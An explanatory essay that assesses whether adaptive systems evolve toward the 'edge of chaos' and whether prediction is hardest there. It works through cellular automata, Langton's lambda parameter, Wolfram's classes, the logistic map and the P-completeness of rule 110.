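# Do adaptive systems evolve toward the edge of chaos, and is prediction hardest there?

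## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The edge of chaos is the boundary region between ordered and chaotic behaviour in a family of systems. An ordered system settles into a fixed state or a short repeating cycle. A chaotic system never settles, and a tiny difference in how it starts soon becomes a large one. Around 1990 several researchers, some of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, proposed that systems which adapt, such as cells, brains and economies, tend to end up on the boundary. They reasoned that such systems have to process information and do so best there. The boundary was also supposed to be where a system's behaviour is hardest to predict.

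The physicist Norman Packard coined the phrase "edge of chaos" in the late 1980s, according to *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Teuscher, 2022), and used it in the title of a 1988 paper. The fullest early statement of the idea was *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* (1990), by Chris Langton, a researcher at Los Alamos. Langton started from the premise that a material can support computation only if it can store, transmit and modify information. Information stays where it is in a frozen system, while in a chaotic one disturbances spread so readily that it decays into noise. Langton concluded that the capacity to compute arises near the transition between the two. He suggested that the forerunners of living things also had to steer "a delicate course between too much order and too much chaos", and that evolution has been the process by which their descendants gained more control over whatever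 might push them off that course. He called this whole interpretation "only a conjecture".

The idea soon reached a wide audience. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist at Santa Fe, wrote about self-organization and evolution for Scientific American in *Antichaos and Adaptation* (1991), and Stein (1992) reviewed a popular book, *Complexity: The Emerging Science at the Edge of Order and Chaos*, in Physics Today. When Horgan (1995) surveyed the field in *From Complexity to Perplexity*, the edge of chaos was the most widely touted definition of complexity, but some Santa Fe researchers already doubted it. One of them, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, called it "a moving target" because its proponents kept changing their definition.

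At least two claims have gone by the name "edge of chaos". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook entry *The Edge of Chaos*, distinguishes the claim that natural selection favours systems near the edge from the claim that systems have some inherent drive toward it. The proposed location of adaptive systems also varies. Kauffman, in *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order*, put the genetic systems of mice, ferns and flies in the ordered regime, close to the edge but not on it.

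### Five premises

The claim, including its recent extension to artificial intelligence, rests on five premises:

1. Families of systems have a boundary between order and chaos.
2. Useful computation, or the ability to adapt, is greatest at that boundary.
3. Selection moves systems there.
4. Prediction is hardest there.
5. AI agents under selection are systems of this kind.

Each premise can fail on its own. A family of systems might pass from order to chaos so gradually, or at such different points for different members, that it has no distinct boundary region. This failure would be the most serious, because the other premises refer to that region.

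Even if the boundary exists, performance can peak elsewhere, as it sometimes does in reservoir computers. A reservoir computer is a network whose internal connections are fixed, so training adjusts only the final step that reads out an answer. According to the review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a study by Carroll found cases where these networks perform best away from the edge of chaos, although engineers had widely believed that they work best exactly at the edge. The reservoir's entropy, a measure of how varied its states are, peaks near the boundary, but its prediction accuracy does not have to.

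Selection also might not favor the abilities that systems have at the boundary. Shalizi objects that nervous systems, immune systems and gene networks evolved to cause actions that raise the organism's fitness, not to transmit information or to be flexible in the abstract. The bacterium *E. coli* needs to digest lactose when no other food is available, and a gene network that manages this will spread whether or not it handles information well. The edge could still be the best place for computing, and organisms could sometimes exploit it, but the objection removes the general reason to expect them there.

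Whether prediction is hardest at the edge of chaos depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Forecasts of a system's exact state far in the future may be worst deep inside the chaotic regime, where forecasts of its averages may be very good.

The premise about AI agents has the shortest history. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends treating a group of adaptive agents as a non-linear dynamical system, meaning a set of equations for how its variables change over time, in which effects need not be proportional to causes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which trading agents with conflicting aims push a market into a chaotic regime where bubbles continually form and collapse. That market is past the edge of chaos, so the scenario supports the edge-of-chaos claim less than it may seem to. There is little direct evidence. *World Model Science*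 (2026), an analysis of twenty-two experiments on agents built from language models, found that under stress, errors stopped being local and began to spread, but it found no "universal or sharply defined critical regime".

### A cellular automaton by hand

Much of the early evidence comes from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated in discrete steps by one fixed rule that looks only at nearby cells. The simplest have a single row of cells, and every cell is either 0 or 1. The rule is a list, the rule table, which gives a cell's next state for every possible pattern of its neighbourhood. With a neighbourhood of three cells (the cell itself and one on each side) there are eight patterns. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, use the majority rule as their example, in which each cell takes the state that most of the three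 cells hold:

| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take a row of eleven cells and join its ends into a circle, so that the first and last cells are neighbours. All cells change at once:

```
start    0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0
step 2   0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 3   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0
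step 4   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0
```

The fourth cell begins as a 0 between two 1s, so the majority is 1 and it turns to 1. The fifth begins as a 1 between two 0s and turns to 0. The solid blocks at either end grow until they replace the alternating stretch. After step 3 nothing changes, so the row has reached a fixed point. The first three steps are the transient, the time before a system settles into its long-run behaviour.

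### Chaos

If the fifth cell starts as 0 instead of 1, the majority rule takes the row to 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 in one step, and the row then stays the same. The two histories end up differing in two cells and never differ in more.

Under a different rule, a cell becomes 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1. If one cell is changed, the two histories differ in three cells after one step. After five steps they differ in nine of the eleven cells the change could have reached, whatever the starting row. This growth of small differences is the core of chaos. The average speed at which a one-cell change spreads through a cellular automaton is its spreading rate. It plays a similar role to the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small errors grow in systems with continuous quantities, though Mitchell and colleagues caution that the two are not the same.

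If a system's state is continuous and an error in measuring it doubles every day, instruments ten times as accurate extend the useful forecast by only a little over three days. The system's distant future therefore can't be predicted in practice, even though it is fully deterministic.

A row of eleven cells has only 2,048 possible configurations, so every rule must eventually repeat itself. A "chaotic" automaton on a finite row is therefore one whose behaviour looks irregular for far longer than the short cycles of an ordered rule.

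### Wolfram's four classes

*Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) sorts one-dimensional automata into four classes by how they behave from a random start. The example rules below come from *Computation and Universality* (2013). Each rule's number is a standard code for its eight-entry table.

- Class 1: almost every starting row ends in the same uniform row (rule 32).
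- Class 2: the row settles into a fixed pattern or a short cycle, and which one depends on the start (rule 10).
- Class 3: the row settles into chaotic behaviour (rule 126).
- Class 4: some starting rows produce complicated localized structures, sometimes long-lived, which may move and collide (rule 110).

The majority rule is rule 232, which *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (2013) lists in class 2. This fits Wolfram's argument that a rule must belong to class 1 or 2 if additional 1s in the neighbourhood can never turn a cell's next state from 1 to 0, because nothing in the rule inhibits growth. The odd-number rule is rule 150, in class 3.

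Class 4 is the relevant class for the edge-of-chaos claim, since Langton and others took it to be the behaviour found between class 2 and class 3. It is also a likely source of the idea that prediction is hardest at the edge of chaos, because Wolfram conjectured that a cell's later value could be calculated by a shortcut in class 3, given enough of the starting row, but that no method in class 4 would be quicker than running the automaton step by step.

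Class 4 is not rigorously defined. Mitchell and colleagues point out that Wolfram gave no membership requirement beyond the loose description above, whereas classes 1 to 3 have counterparts in the theory of dynamical systems. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram recalled that he had first based the classes "purely on the general visual appearance" of the patterns, and he argued that more detailed properties later turned out to match them. But the assignments have changed. In 1984 he found no class 4 behaviour among the three-cell rules, while the 2013 lists include four of them in class 4, including rule 110.

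Karel Culik and Sheng Yu formally defined Wolfram's classes of cellular automata and proved that no general procedure can decide which class a given automaton belongs to. *On the classifiability of Cellular Automata* shows that one of Wolfram's schemes sorts pairs of a rule and a starting row, but not the rules themselves. Assigning a rule to class 4 is therefore partly a judgement about pictures of its behaviour. Tests of the edge-of-chaos claim need a measurable quantity instead, and Langton's lambda parameter was the first serious candidate.

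### Critical points and power laws

Physicists have a stricter notion of a boundary, the critical point. It is the parameter value at which a system passes from one regime to another and correlations reach across the whole system. *The Affordance is the Message* (2026) illustrates the idea with Boids, a 1987 model of flocking in which each simulated bird steers toward its neighbours, matches their heading and avoids crowding. The weights on these three tendencies act as the parameter. In a narrow range of weights between those that make the flock rigid and those that scatter it, one bird's turn can spread through the whole flock without breaking it up.

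Some boundaries have no critical point. Ice melts abruptly at a definite temperature, and correlations do not stretch across the sample as it approaches that temperature. Langton's favourite comparison for the boundary between order and chaos was the transition between solids and fluids, which is also abrupt. Other writers use "edge of chaos" more loosely. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026), a study of competing neural networks on a grid, detects the edge with a score that multiplies a pattern's variety by its compressibility. The score is near zero for pure order and pure noise and high for anything structured in between, so a high score does not prove that the system is near a transition.

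Critical systems often produce power laws, in which the probability of an event of size s is proportional to s raised to a fixed negative power. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a power law in a model of agents that learn and face selection. The sizes of the model's avalanches, the chains of events set off by one small disturbance, follow a power law with exponent −1.5. An avalanche ten times as large is then about 32 times as rare, whether one compares sizes 10 and 100 or 1,000 and 10,000. Avalanches therefore have no typical size, unlike human heights, which are mostly close to the average. With an exponent this shallow, the rare large avalanches account for most of the combined size of all avalanches.

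A power law alone does not establish a critical point, because growth in which the big get bigger can also produce a power law. James Crutchfield, a physicist and one of Mitchell's co-authors, told Horgan that a useful theory needs "not only statistics but also mechanisms". A critical point does not imply selection either, since model sandpiles reach a critical state without selection.

### Genetic algorithms

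To test whether selection moves systems toward the boundary, researchers can use a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best-scoring candidates and makes new ones by recombining and mutating old ones. Rule tables suit this method because each can be written as a string of digits. The majority rule in the table above is 00010111, and the odd-number rule is 01101001.

In the version Mitchell and colleagues describe, the computer scores every rule in a population on some task, ranks them, discards some from the bottom and replaces those with offspring of the rest. To make offspring, it cuts two parent strings at the same random place and swaps the pieces. Cutting the two rules above after the third digit, for example, gives 00001001 and 01110111. It then flips an occasional digit at random and repeats the cycle with the new population. A rule with a seven-cell neighbourhood has a table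 of 128 entries, so there are 2 to the power 128 possible rules, far too many to try one by one.

A population can also drift, meaning that mutation, recombination and chance move it regardless of its scores. Of the 256 possible eight-digit tables, 70 contain exactly four 1s and only one contains none, so random changes alone will move a population of tables with few 1s toward tables with about four. If evolving rules gather in some region, an experimenter has to rule out drift before concluding that selection moved them there.

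## Langton's lambda parameter and whether it locates the boundary

Langton wanted to arrange cellular automata so that he could move from orderly to chaotic behaviour, much as a physicist raises a temperature. The rules have no natural order. With eight states per cell and a five-cell neighbourhood, a rule table has 32,768 entries, so there are 8^32,768 possible tables. He ordered them by a single number, lambda (λ), the fraction of a table's entries that lead to a state other than one chosen "quiescent" state.

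Let K be the number of states, N the number of cells in a neighbourhood and n the number of entries that lead to the quiescent state. The table has K^N entries, so

λ = (K^N − n) / K^N

In John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, each cell is dead or alive. A neighbourhood consists of a cell and the eight around it, so the rule table has 2^9 = 512 entries. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, which can happen in 56 ways. A living cell survives with two or three living neighbours, which can happen in 28 + 56 = 84 ways. If "dead" is the quiescent state, 140 entries lead to another state, so λ = 140/512 ≈ 0.273. The majority rule has four 1s among its eight entries, so its λ is 0.5.

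At λ = 0 every cell goes quiescent in one step. With K states, the rule table is most mixed at λ = 1 − 1/K, where every state appears in it equally often. That is 0.5 for two states, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Langton mostly studied the range between these two values of λ.

A rule's λ depends partly on which state one calls quiescent. Rule 110 has five 1s in its table, so its λ is 5/8 with 0 as the quiescent state. Rule 137 behaves identically with the 0s and 1s exchanged, but its λ is 3/8. With two states, the transition should therefore appear twice, once on each side of 0.5.

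Langton built his tables in two ways. In the first, he filled each entry at random, choosing the quiescent state with probability 1 − λ and otherwise one of the other states. In the second, he started with an almost entirely quiescent table and replaced a few entries at a time, so he could watch a single table change as λ rose. He also required that a neighbourhood whose cells all share one state lead to that state, and that rotating a neighbourhood not change the result.

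### Transients in one dimension

For his first survey Langton used rows of 128 cells joined into a circle, with four states and a neighbourhood of five cells. He raised λ step by step and timed the transient:

| λ | Length of transient | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 to 10 steps | fixed or simple repeating structures |
| 0.40 | about 60 steps | structures that repeat after about 40 steps |
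| 0.45 | almost 1,000 steps | structures that repeat after about 100 steps, some of them moving along the row |
| 0.50 | about 12,000 steps | periodic in the end |
| 0.75 | 1 step | random-looking |

The transients are short at both ends of the λ range and very long in the middle, but the timings do not all measure the same thing. Up to λ = 0.50, they measure the time until the row repeats itself. At λ = 0.75, they measure the time until the row looks typically random, because a row of 128 four-state cells has 4^128 configurations and would take too long to repeat.

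Langton also varied the length of the row. At low λ a longer row took no longer to settle, but near 0.50 the settling time grew steeply with length. This difference matters more than the 12,000 steps do. When settling time does not depend on length, each stretch of the row settles by itself, and no cell's final state depends on anything beyond some fixed distance. Settling time that keeps growing with length means distant parts of the row are still affecting each other. On an infinite row, the settling time would then have no upper limit, as one expects at a critical point.

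### Entropy in two dimensions

The second survey was much larger, with about 10,000 runs of two-dimensional automata. Each cell had eight possible states and a plus-shaped neighbourhood of five cells. Langton measured each automaton's single-cell entropy, which is 0 bits if the cells are always in the same state and 3 bits if all eight states are equally common.

The entropies fell into two groups with a gap between them. Wootters and Langton describe the gap in a similar set of runs in *Is There a Sharp Phase Transition for Deterministic Cellular Automata?*, with one hundred random tables for each value of λ. Some automata had entropies near zero and were typically periodic. Most of the others had entropies above about 0.84 bits and were typically chaotic. At 0.84 bits, roughly one cell in nine is in a non-quiescent state.

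Langton also measured mutual information, the amount that the state of one cell reveals about the state of another. It is zero in a uniform pattern, where every cell's state is already known, and close to zero in a random one, where cells are independent. When he plotted it against entropy, it peaked at about 0.32 of the maximum entropy, or 0.96 bits, just above the gap. So the automata with the highest mutual information did lie close to the divide between order and chaos.

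When Langton raised λ in a single table, its entropy typically stayed near zero and then jumped over the gap, but each table jumped at a different λ. At a given λ, some tables may have jumped and others not, so the average over many tables rises smoothly even if every table changes abruptly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the averages therefore show no sharp transition, and that individual rules differ widely from the average for most values of λ.

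*Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) repeated the experiment with automata that had six states and a range of two cells on each side. Individual automata again became chaotic at different values of λ, and complex automata fell in the same range of λ as much simpler ones. To account for this, the researchers measured each automaton's distance from its own transition. This correction is sensible, but it requires running the automaton to find the transition, and λ was attractive because it can be calculated from the rule table alone.

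The critical value of lambda varies from one family of automata to another. It is about 0.5 in Langton's one-dimensional survey, while Packard put the critical regions of two-state rules with seven-cell neighbourhoods near 0.23 and 0.83.

Most of the jumps in Langton's entropy data look like first-order transitions, which are abrupt, like the melting of ice. A critical point belongs to a second-order transition, in which the system changes continuously, and only some of his rule tables passed through intermediate values. The review *Dynamical criticality* (2015) nevertheless associates Langton's transition with the properties of a second-order one, including transients that follow a power law. His long transients fit that description, but most of the jumps do not.

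### Four rules with the same lambda

The elementary rules, which have two states and a three-cell neighbourhood, are a hard test for λ, which can take only nine values among them. Each of the following four rules has four 1s in its table, so all have λ = 1/2, the value at which a two-state table is most mixed and its behaviour should be most chaotic.

| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
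|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 204 (identity) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 232 (majority) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under rule 204 every cell keeps its state, so the row never changes. Under rule 232 small blocks disappear and the row freezes. Under rule 90 a cell becomes 1 when its two neighbours differ, and under rule 30 the row looks so irregular that patterns are hard to find.

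Schüle and Stoop (2011), in *A Full Computation-relevant Topological Dynamics Classification of Elementary Cellular Automata*, sorted all the elementary rules by how they respond to small changes on an infinite row. Their four classes come from earlier work by Gilman and Kůrka:

- Equicontinuous: if two starting rows agree over a long enough stretch, their histories stay close forever. Rule 204 is in this class.
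- Almost equicontinuous: this holds for some starting rows but not for all. Rule 232 is an example.
- Sensitive but not positively expansive: every starting row has others arbitrarily close to it whose histories eventually separate from its own by a fixed amount. Rule 30 is an example.
- Positively expansive: the histories of any two different starting rows eventually separate by a fixed amount. Rule 90 is an example.

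So a single value of λ covers all four classes. Rule 232, the majority rule, shows how the intermediate behaviour arises. Under this rule, two neighbouring 0s never change, whatever lies on either side of them, so nothing can pass through them. Schüle and Stoop proved that an elementary rule falls into one of the two orderly classes exactly when it has such a blocking pattern, and that checking patterns of at most four cells is always enough to tell. Whether a blocking pattern exists depends on which entries of the table contain the 1s, whereas λ depends only on how many 1s there are.

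Among these rules, λ has one exact connection to chaos, under the mathematician Robert Devaney's definition, which Schüle and Stoop use. The definition requires sensitivity to initial conditions, some mixing of the whole space of configurations, and repeating configurations arbitrarily close to every other. An elementary rule can meet it only if every configuration has a predecessor, which requires four 0s and four 1s in the rule table. Every strictly chaotic elementary rule therefore has λ = 1/2, but so do the identity and majority rules, which are not chaotic. The definition also counts rule 170 as chaotic, although it merely shifts the whole row by one cell at each step.

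Langton wrote that λ is only roughly correlated with behaviour for elementary rules, and suggested that this was why earlier classifications had missed the transition. He therefore used at least four states and five-cell neighbourhoods, which give tables of 1,024 entries or more. His restrictions would also exclude rules 90 and 30, because both turn a uniform row of 1s into 0s. But rule 150, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, satisfies both restrictions and is strictly chaotic at λ = 1/2, so the restrictions do not make λ reliable for elementary rules.

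λ describes the typical rule better when tables are larger, because random arrangements of many entries tend to resemble each other, but exceptions remain. Every family has an identity rule, which leaves each cell unchanged. Each state appears equally often in its table, so with K states its λ is always 1 − 1/K. For four states that is 0.75, the value at which Langton's random tables produced random-looking rows after a single step. Identity rules and others like them become extremely rare as tables grow, so a random sample will miss them. But a genetic algorithm may find and copy a rare kind of table if it scores well, and the typical table at that λ will then be a poor guide to the evolved one.

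### Whether the transition can be made sharp

Wootters and Langton asked whether the range of lambda values at which the transition occurs would shrink to a point as rule tables grew. They concluded that adding states and enlarging neighbourhoods, both of which make the table larger, have opposite effects on that range.

A single non-quiescent cell in a two-dimensional grid of quiescent ones gives a rough estimate of the λ at which activity starts to spread. With the plus-shaped neighbourhood, the cell affects itself and its four neighbours, and each of these five cells becomes non-quiescent with probability λ. The next step therefore has 5λ non-quiescent cells on average, so activity dies out if λ is below 1/5 and grows if it is above. For a neighbourhood of N cells the threshold is 1/N. Wootters and Langton reached the same thresholds by mean-field theory, which treats the states of neighbouring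 cells as independent. The threshold approaches zero as the neighbourhood grows, and they expected no transition to remain in the limit.

With infinitely many states, a finite grid running for a finite time will practically never produce the same neighbourhood twice, unless all the cells in that neighbourhood are quiescent. Each update therefore uses a new random entry in the rule table, which can be simulated by tossing a biased coin. An all-quiescent neighbourhood stays quiescent, and any other leads to a non-quiescent state with probability λ. Wootters and Langton simulated this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells and found a sharp transition at about λ = 0.27. The entropy rose continuously from zero, but its slope changed abruptly, and transients grew longer as λ approached the transition from below. They concluded that the transition appears to be second-order.

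The threshold is higher than the 0.2 from the rough calculation because active cells cluster together and affect many of the same neighbours. Its closeness to the Game of Life's 0.273 looks like a coincidence, because Life has two states and a nine-cell neighbourhood, and the calculation does not apply to it.

This is the strongest evidence about λ for premise 1, that some families of systems have a boundary between order and chaos. But the boundary is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many states. Wootters and Langton estimated that the width of the transition region shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of states, so going from 8 states to 70 would make it only about three times narrower, while the table would grow to about 1.7 billion entries. The limit also replaces a fixed rule with something that behaves like a series of coin tosses, which is unpromising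 to program. The finite tables that anyone would evolve have a broad zone where ordered and chaotic rules mix. Wootters and Langton limited their conclusions to two-dimensional automata with a quiescent state and did not know whether they would hold elsewhere.

### Better parameters

The same analysis explains most of the mixing. Wootters and Langton grouped the table's entries by how many of the five cells are quiescent and computed a separate fraction for each group, instead of one for the whole table. In the eight-state family, only 35 of the 32,768 entries have four quiescent cells and one active one. These entries determine whether a lone active cell dies out or spreads, yet they hardly affect λ. Among random tables built with λ = 1/2, the fraction of these 35 entries that lead to quiescence has a standard deviation of 0.156, compared with 0.006 for λ itself.

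Wootters and Langton proposed replacing λ with an estimate, calculated from these separate fractions, of the share of cells that will end up quiescent. They expected a sharper transition even with eight states, but they did not run the experiment, and they noted that some automata around λ = 0.5 were periodic although the estimate would classify them as chaotic. They also did not consider the new parameter a natural one. For a closer parallel with physics, they suggested plotting entropy against something measured from the running automaton, such as a "temperature" based on how fast differences expand. They warned that one variable might not be enough, just as a plot of water's entropy against temperature would not show a sharp boiling point if the pressure varied wildly.

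Howard Gutowitz's work includes a hierarchy of descriptions of an automaton's rule table. λ is the simplest, mean-field theory is the next, and higher levels describe the table in more detail. Langton defended λ as a coarse first map, since the finer schemes spread the rules over many dimensions and are harder to search. The map is useful because very low values of λ reliably give fixed or short-period behaviour, and a search for complicated rules should begin in the middle of the range. Schüle and Stoop's classification is exact where it applies, but it doesn't order the rules along a line. As with Wolfram's classes, no general procedure can classify every one-dimensional automaton in this way.

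### From long transients to computation

Langton's argument for premise 2, that computation works best near the boundary, builds on his premise that a computing material must store, transmit and modify information. A long computation may have to keep information for arbitrarily long times and send it arbitrarily far. A system that supports computations of any length must therefore be capable of unlimited correlations in space and time, though short computations don't need them. Langton looked for computation near a critical point because correlations become long there in both space and time.

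Langton supported the argument with an analogy to the halting problem, which is that no general method can decide in advance whether a computer program will stop. He thought it was similarly difficult to tell whether an automaton near the transition will ever settle, and called this the "freezing problem". The surveys fit the argument, but they measured transients, entropy and mutual information, and none tested whether an automaton could compute anything. The link to computation therefore remained a conjecture, as Langton had said.

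An automaton must be able to produce long transients to carry out arbitrarily long computations, but having long transients does not mean it can compute.

Rule 18 is a good example of a rule with long transients but simple underlying dynamics. Under it, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours is 1 (neighbourhoods 001 and 100), so λ = 1/4. The patterns it produces look random, but *The Attractor-Basin Portrait of a Cellular Automaton* (Hanson and Crutchfield, 1992) identifies the order in them. Suppose that every second cell in a stretch is 0 and the cells between them are unrestricted. Each unrestricted cell has a 0 on both sides and becomes 0, while each of the old 0s becomes 1 if its neighbours differ. The stretch therefore keeps the same form, shifted by one cell, and its unrestricted cells follow rule 90.

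Hanson and Crutchfield called such a stretch a domain, and the defect where two domains meet out of step a dislocation. Their filter, a small machine, reads the row from left to right and marks each place where the alternation breaks. Filtering turned the apparently random pattern into particles that wander at random and annihilate in pairs when they meet. By their formula, there is about one particle for every 35 cells after 100 steps, and one for every 350 after 10,000.

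Randomly wandering particles take a time proportional to the square of the distance between them to meet, so Rule 18 takes longer to settle on longer rows, much as Langton's automata did near λ = 0.50. But the settling consists of particles meeting by chance and disappearing, and Hanson and Crutchfield concluded that the computational complexity of such automata is "more apparent than real".

Filters also weaken the claim that chaotic automata cannot compute. In *Computational Mechanics of Cellular Automata*, Hanson and Crutchfield applied one to rule 54 and found several kinds of interacting particles, and in *Turbulent Pattern Bases for Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield and Hanson (1993) used the method on turbulent patterns. Mitchell and colleagues argue from this work that entropy and similar statistics can miss structures like those of Wolfram's class 4, and that a filter might conceivably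 reveal a universal computer, one able to run any program, inside an automaton that looks completely random. Rule 18 does not establish anything that strong. Schüle and Stoop cite a proof by Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel that some system is both chaotic and universal, as the three define universality. Chaos in the strict sense therefore does not rule out computation, though systems that are both chaotic and universal may still be rare.

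Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three meanings of computation: performing a useful task on any input, being able to simulate a programmable computer from a specially prepared starting row, and storing and transferring information, whether or not this serves a purpose. Langton was mostly concerned with simulating a computer. An organism or an economy is very unlikely to begin in a specially prepared state, so even if universal computers were proven to cluster at the boundary, we would learn little about where adaptation should lead. Evidence about useful tasks would be more relevant, but Mitchell and colleagues found no experiment that had linked λ to an independent measure of computing ability. Packard's evolution experiment was meant to establish such a link.

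The 2021 repetition of Langton's survey added a new measure, integrated information, which is roughly the information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. It was largest at intermediate λ, where the automata became chaotic. This strengthens the case that the patterns there are the most intricate, but it is again a measure of the patterns, not of what an automaton can do.

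Schüle and Stoop defend a version of premise 2 without λ. They conjecture that a universal elementary rule must be sensitive to small changes, and that some configurations must have no predecessor under it, which keeps it from being strictly chaotic. Rule 110, the only elementary rule for which they cite a proof of universality, meets both conditions. They place such rules at the "edge of chaos", by which they mean the class of rules whose behaviour is neither simple nor strictly chaotic. Rule 18 and Wolfram's class 3 example, rule 126, also meet both conditions, so their edge-of-chaos class includes many more rules than anyone suspects of computing. Wolfram suggested that rule 73 might be universal although it is not sensitive. Schüle and Stoop reply that it might be sensitive on the special starting rows he had in mind.

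They also mention a drawback of computing there. If a universal rule has to be sensitive, changing a single input cell may completely change the output, which could limit the rule's usefulness in a physical or biological system, where small errors are unavoidable.

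## What "hard to predict" means and where each difficulty peaks

When one changed input cell ruins the output of a sensitive rule, prediction has failed in only one of several possible ways. Premise 4, that prediction is hardest at the edge of chaos, could refer to any of four tasks:

- working out the exact state of a system at some later time
- telling how the system will end up, for example whether it will ever settle
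- estimating its averages, and the time of its next large event
- remembering enough of its past to forecast as well as anyone could

These tasks are not all hardest in the same place.

### The exact later state

The logistic map is a very simple system whose edge of chaos has a precise location. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

x′ = r x (1 − x)

and then repeats the operation on the result. For values of the parameter r between 1 and 3, x settles at a single value. Just above 3 it alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight. The doublings come closer and closer together until the period becomes infinite at r ≈ 3.56995, the onset of chaos. From there up to r = 4 the map is mostly chaotic, with windows of periodic behaviour in between.

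A small error in x grows or shrinks by a factor of about |r(1 − 2x)| in one step. The Lyapunov exponent L is the average logarithm of that factor along the map's history:

L = average of ln |r(1 − 2x)|

After t steps, an error is about exp(Lt) times its original size. If L is negative, errors die out. If it is positive, they grow exponentially, and the map is chaotic. (Physicists often write this exponent as λ, but it has nothing to do with Langton's parameter.)

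At r = 4 the exponent is ln 2, so errors double on average at each step, but the growth is uneven. Suppose the true starting value is 0.3 and the measurement is off by one millionth. After three steps the error is only 1.3 times its original size, because the map has just passed through 0.54, near the middle of its range, where it is almost flat. After seven steps the error is 93 times its original size. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so after about 20 steps the error is as large as the whole range and the forecast is worthless.

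The entropy rate measures the same difficulty in bits. If we record 1 whenever x is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, the map's history becomes a string of binary digits. The entropy rate h is the uncertainty about the next digit that remains for a forecaster who knows the whole past. It is the limit of H(n) − H(n−1) as n grows, where H(n) is the entropy of strings of n digits. A map that repeats itself has an entropy rate of zero, while at r = 4 the rate is 1 bit per step, the same as for a fair coin. A starting value accurate to one part in a million contains about 20 binary digits of information, and each step at r = 4 uses up one of them.

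Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, note that the Lyapunov exponent and the entropy rate are both highest for random systems. The tent map is a simple example. It multiplies x by a number a if x is below 1/2 and multiplies 1 − x by a otherwise, so every step makes a small error a times as large. Its entropy rate is log₂ a, which rises from zero at a = 1, where chaos begins, to 1 bit at a = 2. The exact state is therefore hardest to forecast at a = 2, the end of the range farthest from the edge of chaos.

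At the onset of chaos in the logistic map, L is zero, so errors cannot grow exponentially. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered that 2^k steps of the map there act on a small region much as one step acts on a region α^k times larger, where α ≈ 2.503. Small errors can therefore grow by a factor of at most about α^k in 2^k steps, or in proportion to t^1.32 over t steps, since log₂ 2.503 ≈ 1.32. At that rate, an error of one millionth would take about 34,000 steps to fill the range, compared with 20 at r = 4.

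Even this overstates the difficulty, because the error never grows that large. Once the map has settled, its values lie in two bands, from about 0.34 to 0.56 and from 0.80 to 0.89, which it visits in turn. Each band contains two narrower ones, which the map also visits in a fixed order, and so on without end. Two values in the same narrow band will share a band at every later step. An error of one millionth therefore never grows beyond about a thousandth, so a forecaster who knows r exactly and measures x once to six decimal places can predict every later value to about three.

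### The final fate

Langton's "freezing problem" is the question of whether an automaton will ever settle. It is easy well below the transition, because a short run gives the answer. It is also easy in the chaotic regime, at least on a long row, because the automaton almost never settles in a practical amount of time. Near the transition, where some of Langton's transients lasted about 12,000 steps, neither outcome can be assumed, so a forecaster has to run the automaton without knowing for how long.

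This is the best evidence for premise 4 from cellular automata, but an automaton that takes a long time to settle is not necessarily hard to predict. Rule 18 settles slowly, yet Hanson and Crutchfield could explain why and calculate how many particles would be left after a given time. Langton's surveys did not test whether a forecaster could predict the outcome faster than by running the automaton.

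For some rules, there is a proof that shortcuts are unlikely. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input size. The P-complete problems are the hardest in P, because any other problem in P can be quickly translated into one of them. Most computer scientists doubt that P-complete problems have drastic shortcuts, even with an enormous number of processors working in parallel. For example, simulating t steps of rule 110 with one processor per cell takes t rounds, and they don't expect a method that takes only, say, the logarithm of t.

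Neary and Woods proved this by showing that rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer, with only a polynomial slowdown. The earlier construction had an exponential slowdown, so it did not rule out a fast way to predict rule 110. If a 100-step program took 2^100 steps of rule 110, a method that predicted t steps in time log t would take about as long as running the program itself.

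### Worst cases and typical cases

The proof uses starting rows built to encode a computation, so it shows that some rows are hard to predict, but not how many. An automaton with such rows can still be easy to predict from random ones. For example, suppose we add a third state, 2, to rule 110, so that a cell becomes 2 whenever it or a neighbour is 2 and otherwise follows rule 110. Predicting this automaton is still P-complete, because rows without any 2s behave exactly as before. But if it starts from a random row in which the three states are equally likely, a cell avoids becoming 2 for t steps only if none of the 2t + 1 cells that could have affected it began as 2, which has probability (2/3)^(2t+1). After ten steps only about one cell in 5,000 is not a 2, so a forecast that a given cell will be 2 is almost always right.

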